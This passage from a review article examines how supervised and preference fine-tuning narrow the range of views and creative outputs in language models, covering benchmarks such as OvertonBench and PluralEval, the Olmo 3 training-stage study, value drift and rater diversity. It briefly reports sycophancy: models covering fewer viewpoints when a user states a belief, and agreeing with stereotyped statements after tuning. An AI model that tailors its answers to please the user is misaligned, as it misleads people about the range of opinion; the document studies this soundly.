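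Lake and colleagues tested only two English datasets and models with at most 7 billion parameters, and they warn that their results don't show that models will handle diverse viewpoints well when the stakes are high. Their evidence does support the narrower claim that a single answer from Llama 2 Chat usually acknowledges more sides of a yes-or-no question than a single answer from its base model.

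### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, consider yes-or-no questions unrealistic and unsuitable for this kind of benchmark. For OvertonBench (the OP-Bench of the first section), they instead asked 1,208 participants, representative of the US population, to rate how well answers from eight models represented their own views. Of the 60 questions, 15 came from a study of political slant in models and 45 from PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. For each question, the researchers grouped participants by which statements they agreed and disagreed with, so that each group represents a viewpoint.

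A model's answer covers a viewpoint if the group that holds it gives the answer a high enough average rating. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, which trains models to cover more viewpoints and evaluates them on the benchmark, requires an average above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints that the model's answers cover, averaged over the questions. A score of 1 would mean that every group felt well represented.

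The eight models had average scores between 0.35 and 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 the highest. They generally scored higher when viewpoints were weighted by how many people held them, which means they covered popular views more often than unpopular ones. On the political questions, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse, covering the views of small groups more often and sometimes missing the majority view.

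These scores count against the idea that a long, balanced answer includes everyone, but the answers may still mention more than four views in ten. Participants rate the whole answer, so they can rate it poorly even when it includes their view. The score is closer to the share of groups that feel well represented, which is a stricter standard than Lake and colleagues used. All eight models are tuned, so we can't tell from this study whether tuning raised or lowered the score. A base model that gives one blunt opinion would presumably represent one group well and the others badly.

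Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation (−0.41) between political neutrality and coverage across the models' answers. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini ranked as the second most slanted model in the earlier study of political slant, but on a subset of the same questions and answers it was by far the best of the eight at representing people's views. An answer can avoid taking sides by saying very little about what each side believes. A tuned model that always answers this way has lost viewpoints, even though a reader might call its answers balanced.

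*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects to coverage as a goal. It argues that the OvertonScore always improves as an answer includes more perspectives, even though including one group's perspective may make another group like the answer less, and longer answers are harder to read. The score does always improve under its definition, but in practice it comes from people's ratings of whole answers, which could go down when a view is added. The point about length matters more, since Lake and colleagues' case rests on answers 11 times as long as the base model's.

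Studies with over a thousand participants are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings. The rank correlation between its results and the human ones was 0.88. Its predictions were less accurate for some models. On the political questions, human ratings placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet seventh of eight, with an adjusted score of 0.226, while Gemini's predicted ratings placed Claude first, with a score of 0.329. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking automated judges against people, particularly for perspectives unfamiliar to the judge, which are the ones where coverage matters most.

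### Views that people volunteer, and answers that bend

OvertonBench depends on which statements the participants saw, while PluralEval, introduced in the first section, starts from opinions that people offered unprompted. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, collected about 1,200 Reddit discussion threads and kept those with a significant number of contradictory views. The benchmark groups similar opinions within each thread and scores a model by the share of groups its answer expresses. This rule is more lenient than OvertonBench's because nobody has to feel represented by the answer as a whole.

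Their main finding is that the models' answers covered fewer of the views in the discussion when the prompt included the user's own belief. This is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with the person using it. A model that gives a broad overview in response to a neutral question may therefore give a narrower one to someone who has made their opinion clear, and people often hint at their opinions in ordinary conversations. None of the other studies in this section varied the user's stated belief.

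Mundada and colleagues also asked models to rank the groups of opinions by expected popularity on Reddit, and the models did poorly. This seems to conflict with the shuffling results in the previous section, which suggested that tuned models can tell which survey answers are popular. But the two tasks differ considerably, because Reddit upvotes reflect who happened to read a thread and when.

One reviewer of the paper pointed out that the method mostly records whether a view is present, so an opinion from a handful of commenters counts about as much as a very popular one. The reviewer also noted that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and the researchers agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform. The area chair, who summarised the reviews, asked for evidence that people would see answers with higher PluralEval scores as more pluralistic, and for checks on the automatic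 matching of answers to opinions. The researchers replied that they had since tested the matching against human judgments and that their findings held.

### Similar compared with what?

Coverage benchmarks ask how many views appear in one answer. Another line of work asks how much the answers differ from each other, and its best-known result is that they hardly differ at all, even between models from different companies. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had put to a chatbot. Most of these ask for creative writing, ideas or explanations, and few are about contested opinions. They selected 100 and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. (They also collected human ratings to test reward models.)

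Jiang and colleagues compared answers using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote identical mottos for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues call this similarity within and between models an Artificial Hivemind, and warn that asking several models may not give real variety.

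Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported similarities between 0.1 and 0.2 for randomly paired answers, which nearly always respond to different questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this baseline is far too low. A description of an imaginary religion and an essay about oxygen share no topic, vocabulary or format, while any two sensible answers to the same question will be much more similar, whoever writes them. The wording of *Artificial Hivemind* differs between versions, and one acknowledges this problem, describing the figure as only a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline".

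As a more demanding baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. They found these pairs among answers from 43 of the original models in two ways. For 50 questions, they used an algorithm to group the answers' embeddings and paired answers from different groups. For 15 questions, they used a language model, Claude Fable 5, to identify the core idea of each answer.

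| Pairs of answers | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, different ideas (language model's labels) | 54% | 20% |
| Same question, different ideas (groups of embeddings) | 61% | 32% |
| Same question, all pairs, as Jiang and colleagues report | 81% | 61% |

(The last row comes from a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the figures for ordinary sampling are at least as high.) Only about 0.05% of pairs of answers to different questions were above 0.8. The new baseline thus accounts for a large part of the original effect, but the rest is still substantial, since ordinary pairs pass 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

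The new baseline could be too strict because all of its answers come from models. If models share a writing style, pairs with different ideas will score as more similar. Schaeffer and colleagues checked for a shared style by comparing answers to different questions. Two answers from the same model had a similarity of 0.111, against 0.109 for answers from two different models, so a model's own style added almost nothing to similarity when the topic changed. They could not rule out that style matters when the topic is the same.

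### What happened to the river

In the most striking example from *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time. They plotted the 1,250 answers and saw two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and re-examined 2,150 answers from the original study. Their clustering methods almost always found more than two clusters in both sets of answers. A two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in the embeddings.

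A more direct check is to read the answers and record what each one compares time to. In the original study, 90.2% of answers compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to weaving. The description of two clusters was wrong, but correcting it hardly makes the models look more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't dispute the concentration, but they found that "time" was among the least diverse of the 12 topics they tried, so other topics would have made a less dramatic example.

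A river appeared in 80.5% of the researchers' own 750 answers, and other comparisons, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier, were rarer. Many of the rarer ones came from 132 answers that offered several metaphors, mainly from five of the models. When the researchers kept only the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number of different comparisons fell from 6.2 to 1.9. This matches the pattern that Lake and colleagues described for opinions, in which variety moves from between answers to within them. Unusual options survive mainly in answers that list several, so a user is unlikely to see them unless the model answers with a list.

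Neither study measured what people would write. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and if most people asked for a metaphor would also choose it, the models would be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but did not use them because they suspected that a majority were written with a language model. They leave open whether the hivemind exists.

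### A human yardstick

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, published in August 2026, provides a human baseline for creative tasks. The human data are 4,000 suggested uses for a rope, 1,000 lists of ten words as unrelated as possible, and 4,435 excerpts of Harry Potter fan fiction, each 200 to 250 words long. For each task, the researchers drew two separate human samples of the same size, one as the reference and the other to show how well a new group of people would cover it.

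They placed all the answers in a common space of embeddings. A model reaches a human answer if at least one of its own lies within a fixed distance. The distance is typical of how far a human answer is from its 15th-nearest human neighbour. *Coverage* is the share of human answers that the model reaches with as many attempts as there are answers in the human sample. The researchers tested five open tuned models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens:

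| Task | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 | Another group of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Unrelated words | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Harry Potter stories | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

All five models were below the human figure at both temperatures. However, on average 94% to 98% of their answers fell within the region that human answers occupy, compared with 90% to 93% for the second group of people. The models' answers were near the centre of that region, and the gap was widest for human answers that resembled few others. If opinions work in the same way, minority views would be lost most often, which fits the results on OvertonBench, where most models tend to cover popular views better.

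The size of the gap depends on how close two answers must be to count as a match. With a stricter cutoff, the models' coverage was 21% to 36% of the human figure, and with a looser one it was 60% to 70%. Two people and two language models also judged 600 pairs of answers. For uses of a rope, they called 77% of the matching pairs clearly similar, against 23% of the others. For events in the stories, the figures were 32% and 11%, so a match between stories often means only a general resemblance. Some of the differences in the fan fiction may also reflect the prompt, because the models wrote in response to a short prompt and people wrote for a community of fans.

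These tasks call for variety but don't involve political or moral views. The study also has no base models, so it shows that tuned models are less varied than people but not when the variety was lost. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) applies a similar design to book reviews, which are closer to opinion. It extracts recurring perspectives from the reviews and measures separately how many of them appear in the models' reviews and how far their proportions differ from those in human reviews. Running that design on a base model and its tuned version would directly test Lake and colleagues' claim. If the claim is right, tuning should raise Overton pluralism and lower distributional pluralism.

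Comparing models with people also helps show whether different models give different answers. In the August study, pooling the output of several models helped less with each model added, and the pool never reached the coverage of a single human sample, even though it contained more answers. This supports the hivemind claim for creative work. On contested questions, however, the best single model in OvertonBench covered 0.41 of the viewpoints and all eight together covered 0.69, so the models did not all leave out the same views. Some of that increase is probably luck, since a viewpoint with eight chances to pass a threshold will pass more often than one with a single chance. Asking several models a contested question would probably still reveal more of the range of opinion than asking one, though for about three in ten viewpoints, the people who held them found no model's answer representative.

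## Which training stage narrows the model

Researchers can find out which stage of training narrows a model if the developer publishes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from the end of each stage. Earlier studies disagree about which stage is responsible. Karouzos and colleagues cite studies that attribute a loss of variety in stories to DPO, in creative tasks to the reward stage, and in reasoning to SFT. They argue that this work concentrated on the training method and neglected the training data.

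### Three ways to train one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared three lines of Olmo 3 models, all of which start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model:

- The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data are about 2.3 million examples written by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. After that come DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs and reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts.
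- The Instruct models answer directly. They go through the same three stages, but their SFT examples come from more sources, including several OpenAI models, and they have about 260,000 preference pairs.
- The six RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

With the base model, that makes 13 checkpoints. The researchers gave them all the same 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics and story writing. Two sets of prompts test value pluralism: PRISM, the chatbot conversations that supplied most of OvertonBench's questions, and WildBench, difficult requests from real users. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt and removed the Think models' written reasoning so that only the final answers counted.

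Their main measure, semantic diversity, is the average distance between the embeddings of two responses to the same prompt. It is 0 if all the responses mean the same thing and close to 1 if they are unrelated. They also calculated the effective number of distinct responses and the contradiction score described in the first section, along with a count of distinct words and phrases, corrected for length.

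### What each stage removed

The figures in this table are percentages of the base model's semantic diversity, so −62 means that a stage removed 62% of what the base model had. (Some rows are a point out because of rounding.)

| Models and tasks | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
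| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | – | – | −7 | 93% |
| Think, PRISM only | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| Instruct, PRISM only | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| RL-Zero, PRISM only | – | – | −5 | 95% |

Nearly all of the Think models' loss of diversity happened during SFT. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, because two teacher models with similar training write similar answers, and a model that imitates them well will be as uniform as they are. This is what we would expect from the first section's account of log loss.

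The Instruct figures are harder to interpret because Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after its own SFT, not from the base model. Diversity fell to 38% of the base level during Think's SFT, rose to 62% during Instruct's SFT, fell to 39% with DPO and ended at 34%. The −38 in the table is the net change over both SFT rounds, so it doesn't show how much variety training the base model directly on Instruct's examples would have removed.

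In the Instruct line, SFT caused a larger net loss of diversity than DPO on nine of the 15 tasks, including both value pluralism tasks. Karouzos and colleagues describe Instruct as the line whose diversity collapses at DPO, which is right for some tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Instruct kept 92% of the base model's diversity after SFT, then lost 48 points at DPO.

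DPO's effect also depends on how much variety the model still has when the stage begins. DPO removed 37% of the diversity that Instruct had left after SFT, but only about 10% of what Think had left. The researchers suggest that once a model writes nearly the same answer every time, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what it already writes, so the training signal is weak. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. Instruct's preference data also differ from Think's, since they include longer conversations and pairs that a GPT model judged.

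Sampling settings make little difference. The study used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. On average, the base model's diversity was only 11% lower at 0.6 than at 1.0.

### The 78% fall on contested questions

Both the Instruct and Think lines lost 78% of their semantic diversity on PRISM, where many of the prompts ask about values. The average distance between two responses fell from 0.41 for the base model to 0.09, and the effective number of distinct responses fell from 4.6 to 1.6 out of a possible 16. However, the wording became more varied, as the score for distinct words and phrases rose from 0.24 to 0.70 for Instruct and 0.74 for Think on a scale from 0 to 1.

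Broader SFT data helped much less on these prompts than it did overall. Retraining the Think model on Instruct's examples restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity across all tasks, but only 13% on PRISM, and it reduced diversity further on WildBench. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want varied output to collect SFT answers from many different models. Their results give little reason to expect that this alone would bring back varied responses to contested questions, perhaps because the additional sources were all language models too.

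Semantic diversity can fall by 78% without 78% of the viewpoints disappearing. If every response becomes a similar overview of the debate, as Lake and colleagues found for Llama 2 Chat, the distances between responses will shrink even if each one mentions more views. Some of the base model's variety was also poor writing. GPT-4.1-mini rated the final Think and Instruct models' responses to PRISM prompts above the base model's more than 90% of the time.

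The contradiction score comes closer to measuring disagreement. A score near 0 means that the responses imply each other, 1 means that they are neutral, and anything above 1 means that on balance they contradict each other. Here are the PRISM results:

| | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Instruct | 1.09 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The Think models' responses still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed, even though their embeddings were very close together. For Instruct, the score dropped below 1, which suggests that its responses became more alike in what they claim as well as in how they read. The entire drop occurred during SFT, and DPO raised the score slightly.

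These changes are small, and the measure is noisy. The classifier that produces the score was trained on single sentences, so the researchers compared each sentence of one response with the sentence in the same position in the other. Two essays that make the same points in a different order could therefore look contradictory or unrelated. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't determine whether Think's contradictions reflect several real positions or an inconsistent model, and that none of their measures can identify which perspectives a model has lost.

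The researchers also checked whether the Think models converge because they reason their way to the same answer. They started each response with an empty reasoning block, which makes the model answer at once. On PRISM, the distance between responses rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, far below the base model's 0.408. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as varied (0.323 instead of 0.161) but much worse, so the paper overstates the result when it reports that diversity didn't recover on any task. The conclusion holds for contested questions, where the uniformity comes from what the model learned in training.

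### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right answer

Some loss of variety is an improvement. If a base model gets a sum wrong in seven different ways and its tuned version always gets it right, the answers have become more uniform because the errors are gone. To separate this from other narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers, marked every response as right or wrong, and measured diversity both among all the responses and among only the right ones, where narrowing can't come from removing errors.

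The share of the lost diversity that was also missing among correct responses varied widely by task. It was 83% in IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, and 57% to 64% in the three mathematics tasks. In the two programming tests, it was 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. However, the base model solved only about 2% of the HumanEval problems on a single attempt, which leaves few correct answers to compare.

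A base model's varied answers can be useful even when many of them are wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the base model was right 56% of the time on one try, and its most common answer over 16 tries was right 80% of the time. With the same method, the final Think model only went from 93.0% to 93.4%, because its 16 answers were nearly identical and added little information.

Opinions can't be split this way, because a question such as whether to restrict immigration has no answer key. One could try to separate coherent responses from incoherent ones, but someone would have to judge coherence, and an automatic judge may mark down unusual opinions. The six tasks show that tuning can reduce the variety of acceptable answers as well as remove bad ones, which makes it harder to argue that nothing of value is lost on contested questions.

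### What the reinforcement learning rewarded

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but whether reinforcement learning narrows a model depends on the reward. Four of the six models were each trained with a different reward, for mathematics, code, following instructions, or a category that the paper calls "general" and doesn't define. The other two are newer mathematics and code models trained for more steps. Karouzos and colleagues describe the reinforcement learning in the Think and Instruct lines as using verifiable rewards.

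There is no reason to expect a reward for correct sums to change what a model writes about abortion. On PRISM, GPT-4.1-mini preferred the RL-Zero responses to the base model's only 52% to 63% of the time, so this training had hardly changed how the models handled such prompts. The general reward might involve a judgment of quality, making it more like a preference, but the model trained on it kept 91% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, close to the code model's 90%.

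Narrower rewards may have reduced diversity more. Averaged over all tasks, the model trained to follow instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and the code model kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a pass-or-fail test for code leaves less room for different solutions.

None of the study's 13 checkpoints was trained with RLHF in the usual sense, using a reward model learned from people's choices. DPO is the only preference stage, and the reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. So the study attributes most of the narrowing to SFT in one family of models, but it doesn't show how a reward model trained on human judgments would have affected the same checkpoints.

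### Where a model gets its stance

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much responses differ, but not which side they take. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured which side responses take instead. They selected 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, and put them to models at regular intervals during training. The models gave five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or is neutral. On a sample of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

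The experiments started from four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They used two datasets for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, mostly OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from 175 examples.

The models quickly took on the most common stance in the dataset they trained on. GPT-4o classified 72% of the relevant WildChat answers as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca answers as supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach a view of immigration, but when the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat, its probability of giving a neutral answer on that topic rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When the same model trained on Alpaca, its probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01,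 while its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained these models further on two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from a language model, and HH-RLHF, in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used DPO, PPO, and SimPO. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the usual algorithm for RLHF, and they ran it with a reward model trained on the same data. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and stops widening the gap between two answers once the preferred one is ahead by a set margin.

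They conclude that preference optimization causes "minimal to no value drift". The changes are usually smaller than those from SFT on WildChat, but some are not small. The table gives the change in the probability of a neutral answer after training on UltraFeedback:

| | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| DPO | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| SimPO | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

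Neutral answers became less common in all nine cases. With PPO and SimPO, supportive answers replaced nearly all of the lost neutral ones, and SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27. With DPO, opposing answers replaced most of the lost neutral answers on immigration and climate. SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18, about as much as SFT did on Alpaca. It seems that SFT sets a model's starting position, and that preference fine-tuning with ordinary data then moves it moderately, away from neutrality in the cases in this table.

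### When the preference data disagree about values

The researchers attribute the small drifts to how little the paired answers in common datasets differ in values. Two answers about immigration, for example, usually differ in length or politeness but take about the same position. DPO and reward models can only learn from the differences between answers, so they learn little from such pairs about which opinion to favor.

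To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model that seldom refuses requests, write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. In one experiment, the supporting answer was always labeled as preferred, and in another, the opposing answer was.

On immigration, the smaller Llama model's drift depended on the algorithm. With DPO, the paper reports a drift of 0.53 towards support when support was the preferred answer. When opposition was preferred, the model moved only partway towards it, because it had rarely opposed immigration after SFT. SimPO moved support by 0.15. PPO hardly moved it (0.00 in one direction and −0.02 in the other), which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. They found that a weaker penalty allowed larger drifts.

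The comparison between algorithms has a weakness because PPO and SimPO used a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, that was a twentieth of DPO's. These are commonly recommended settings, but PPO's stability may be partly due to the small steps as well as to the penalty. The experiment does show that preference fine-tuning can change a model's opinions considerably if the preferences are about opinions. In that case, a dataset in which raters consistently choose one side would teach the model that side.

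Bhatia and colleagues measured the average stance on a topic, not how much the answers varied. Suppose one model supports immigration in half of its answers to every question and opposes it in the other half, while another always supports it on half the questions and always opposes it on the rest. Both have the same average, but the second has no variety on any one question. The "neutral" label also includes detailed accounts of both sides as well as refusals to discuss the subject. A shift of 0.38 towards neutral answers could therefore mean that a model covers more views or that it covers none.

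These results come from models of up to 8 billion parameters. For larger models, Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 blog post by Engels and others, which reports that SFT is also the main source of safety behaviour in Google's Gemini.

### Perplexity in older models

An earlier study, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024), used standard RLHF with human preferences and measured spread, though not on opinions. The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They ran SFT on the preferred answers, then ran PPO and DPO separately on the resulting models. The reward model for PPO matched people's choices on 69% of new pairs.

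They reported *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain a model is about each token it writes. A perplexity of 7 is equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens, so a lower figure means a narrower distribution.

| Model | Base | After SFT | SFT, then PPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 7.10 | 6.32 | 6.25 | 6.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 6.78 | 6.64 | 6.43 | 6.40 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.55 | 6.08 | 5.92 | 6.02 |
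| LLaMA 7B | 6.38 | 6.10 | 5.72 | 5.94 |

Every stage made every model more predictable. SFT caused most of the drop in unpredictability in the smallest and largest Pythia models, while PPO caused most of it in Pythia 2.8B. PPO also caused the larger drop in LLaMA, 0.38 compared with 0.28 for SFT. The total drops were between 5% and 13%, much smaller than those in Olmo 3.

These figures are not directly comparable. Perplexity concerns individual tokens, while semantic diversity concerns whole responses, and in Olmo 3 word choice became more varied while meaning became less varied. The text here was up to 50 tokens long, and the prompts were the beginnings of sentences likely to draw out offensive language. Li and colleagues also trained their two largest models with a learning rate a thousandth of the one Bhatia and colleagues used for SFT. How much a stage narrows a model must depend partly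 on how hard the developer trains in that stage, which can vary for both SFT and RLHF.

In another test, closer to opinions, Li and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about demographic groups. The share a model agreed with rose from less than 0.4 to more than 0.8 after tuning, and SFT caused most of the increase. The researchers suspect sycophancy, since data that reward helpfulness may teach a model to agree with whatever the user says.

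### How much of the blame belongs to preferences

These studies measured the effects of more than preference fine-tuning, so a phrase such as "narrowing after tuning" would describe the evidence better. In Olmo 3, SFT caused most of the narrowing on contested questions. In the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, the models got their stances from SFT. This fits the earlier survey results, where Tulu, trained only with SFT, narrowed about as much as models that also had RLHF.

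Preference fine-tuning still contributes to the narrowing. DPO removed more than a third of the variety left in the Instruct models, and PPO and DPO lowered perplexity below its level after SFT in all four of the older models. Murthy and colleagues found lower diversity after preference fine-tuning in models that had mostly already been instruction-tuned. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that RLHF reduced diversity more than SFT did, which contradicts the Olmo 3 result, at least for tasks such as summarisation.

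The order of the stages also biases the comparison towards blaming SFT. SFT almost always comes before preference fine-tuning, so it starts with a more varied model, and the later stages can only remove the variety that is left. A fair test would apply DPO or RLHF directly to a base model and compare the result with SFT on the same model. The RL-Zero models allow this comparison only for RL with verifiable rewards.

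Raters' preferences can also enter a model through SFT. Li and colleagues' SFT data were the answers that raters had preferred, so their models began to learn raters' tastes before preference fine-tuning started. The SFT data for the other models came largely from chatbots that their developers had already tuned. A model that learns to imitate GPT-3.5 will pick up some of the habits that GPT-3.5 acquired from its own raters, even if it is never trained on preference pairs. If so, preference fine-tuning would still be the cause of the narrowing, but it would have taken place in an earlier model.

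The evidence for this kind of inheritance is mixed. Models trained on WildChat did pick up the neutrality of its GPT-3.5 answers. But the Alpaca model narrowed least of the six in the comparison by Sorensen and colleagues, even though its training answers came from text-davinci-003, which usually put more than 99% of its probability on one survey option. To settle this, researchers would need to run SFT twice from the same base model, once on answers written by many different people and once on answers from a tuned chatbot, and then train both models on the same preference data.

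None of these three studies separated the source of the answers from the training method, or varied the mixture of opinions among the people whose preferences the model learned from. The next section describes an experiment that comes closer, with a controlled mixture of opinions. Jang and colleagues also compared training stages, in OLMo 2, and the section on prompting covers their results. Until a study separates source from method, the safest description is that SFT usually does the most narrowing in current open models, preference fine-tuning usually adds to it, and the choice of data can change the size of either effect.

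## Whether uniform raters are the cause

A common explanation for narrowing is that the people who rate answers are too much alike. It combines three separate claims:

- The raters have similar backgrounds and outlooks, so the model learns one group's tastes.
- The raters disagree with each other, but the training process discards their disagreements.
- The answers that raters compare are so similar that raters can't express their disagreements.

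The claims call for different remedies. Recruiting a wider range of raters won't help if training discards their disagreements, or if every answer they see expresses the same view.

### Who the raters are

Open datasets provide some information about raters, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. HH-RLHF, which Bhatia and colleagues and Li and colleagues used, has 169,352 comparisons from only 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each. The comparisons are all in English and aren't linked to individual raters. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 people and links each comparison to its rater. It also includes groups of US and UK raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. In both datasets, only one person rated each prompt, so we can't tell whether a second person would have disagreed.

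Recruiting a wider range of people can't help when language models do the rating, as they did for UltraFeedback and for the model pairs that Murthy and colleagues tested. The judgments of a single model that does all the rating may well be more uniform than those of any group of people.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a rater's background matters. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that each response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotypically biased or helpful. An uncensored 7-billion-parameter model wrote the responses, so some were likely to be offensive.

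Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered categories, so they are presumably differences in the odds of a higher rating rather than in the rating itself.

People in the same group also disagreed a lot. Within each of the six groups the researchers compared, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would predict. A panel drawn from one group would therefore still disagree a lot, and balancing a panel by gender, politics and ethnicity would capture only part of the variety among people.

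Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results:

| Raters compared | Quality scored | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
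| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

For comparison, training on all raters' toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 relative to the untuned models. Using women's ratings instead of men's therefore changed toxicity about a seventh as much as the tuning did.

The groups that gave higher scores for emotional awareness produced models that scored lower on it, which may seem odd. One possible reason is that ratings change a model less when raters find most responses acceptable. Another is that GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness may be closer to that of liberal and White raters. The researchers found 85% agreement between its scores and human experts' judgments, but those judgments also reflect the experts' own standards.

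This study shows that a rater's background affects a model's tone, but it can't show whether uniform raters narrow the views a model expresses. The scores measure toxicity and emotional awareness, not which views a response expresses. The researchers also set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give essentially the same response to a prompt every time.

Raters with different opinions could also share a taste in style. Suppose most people, whatever their politics, prefer an answer that sounds confident to one that admits doubt. Even a perfectly representative panel would then teach a model to give one assertive answer. None of the five qualities in the study by Ali and colleagues measures confidence, so their results neither support nor rule out this explanation.

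### What happens to disagreement

At least two people rated every response in that study, and their ratings differed in about 85% of cases. That figure counts any difference, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree", so it shows less disagreement than it seems to. Three people who chose points on the scale at random would differ 96% of the time.

Ali and colleagues combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained models on each version. The table shows how much each one reduced toxicity compared with the untuned models:

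| Ratings in the training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The amount of data could explain some of the differences, since keeping every rating gives 5,475 examples, while requiring full agreement leaves roughly 15% of the 1,761 responses. But averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also produces only one rating per response.

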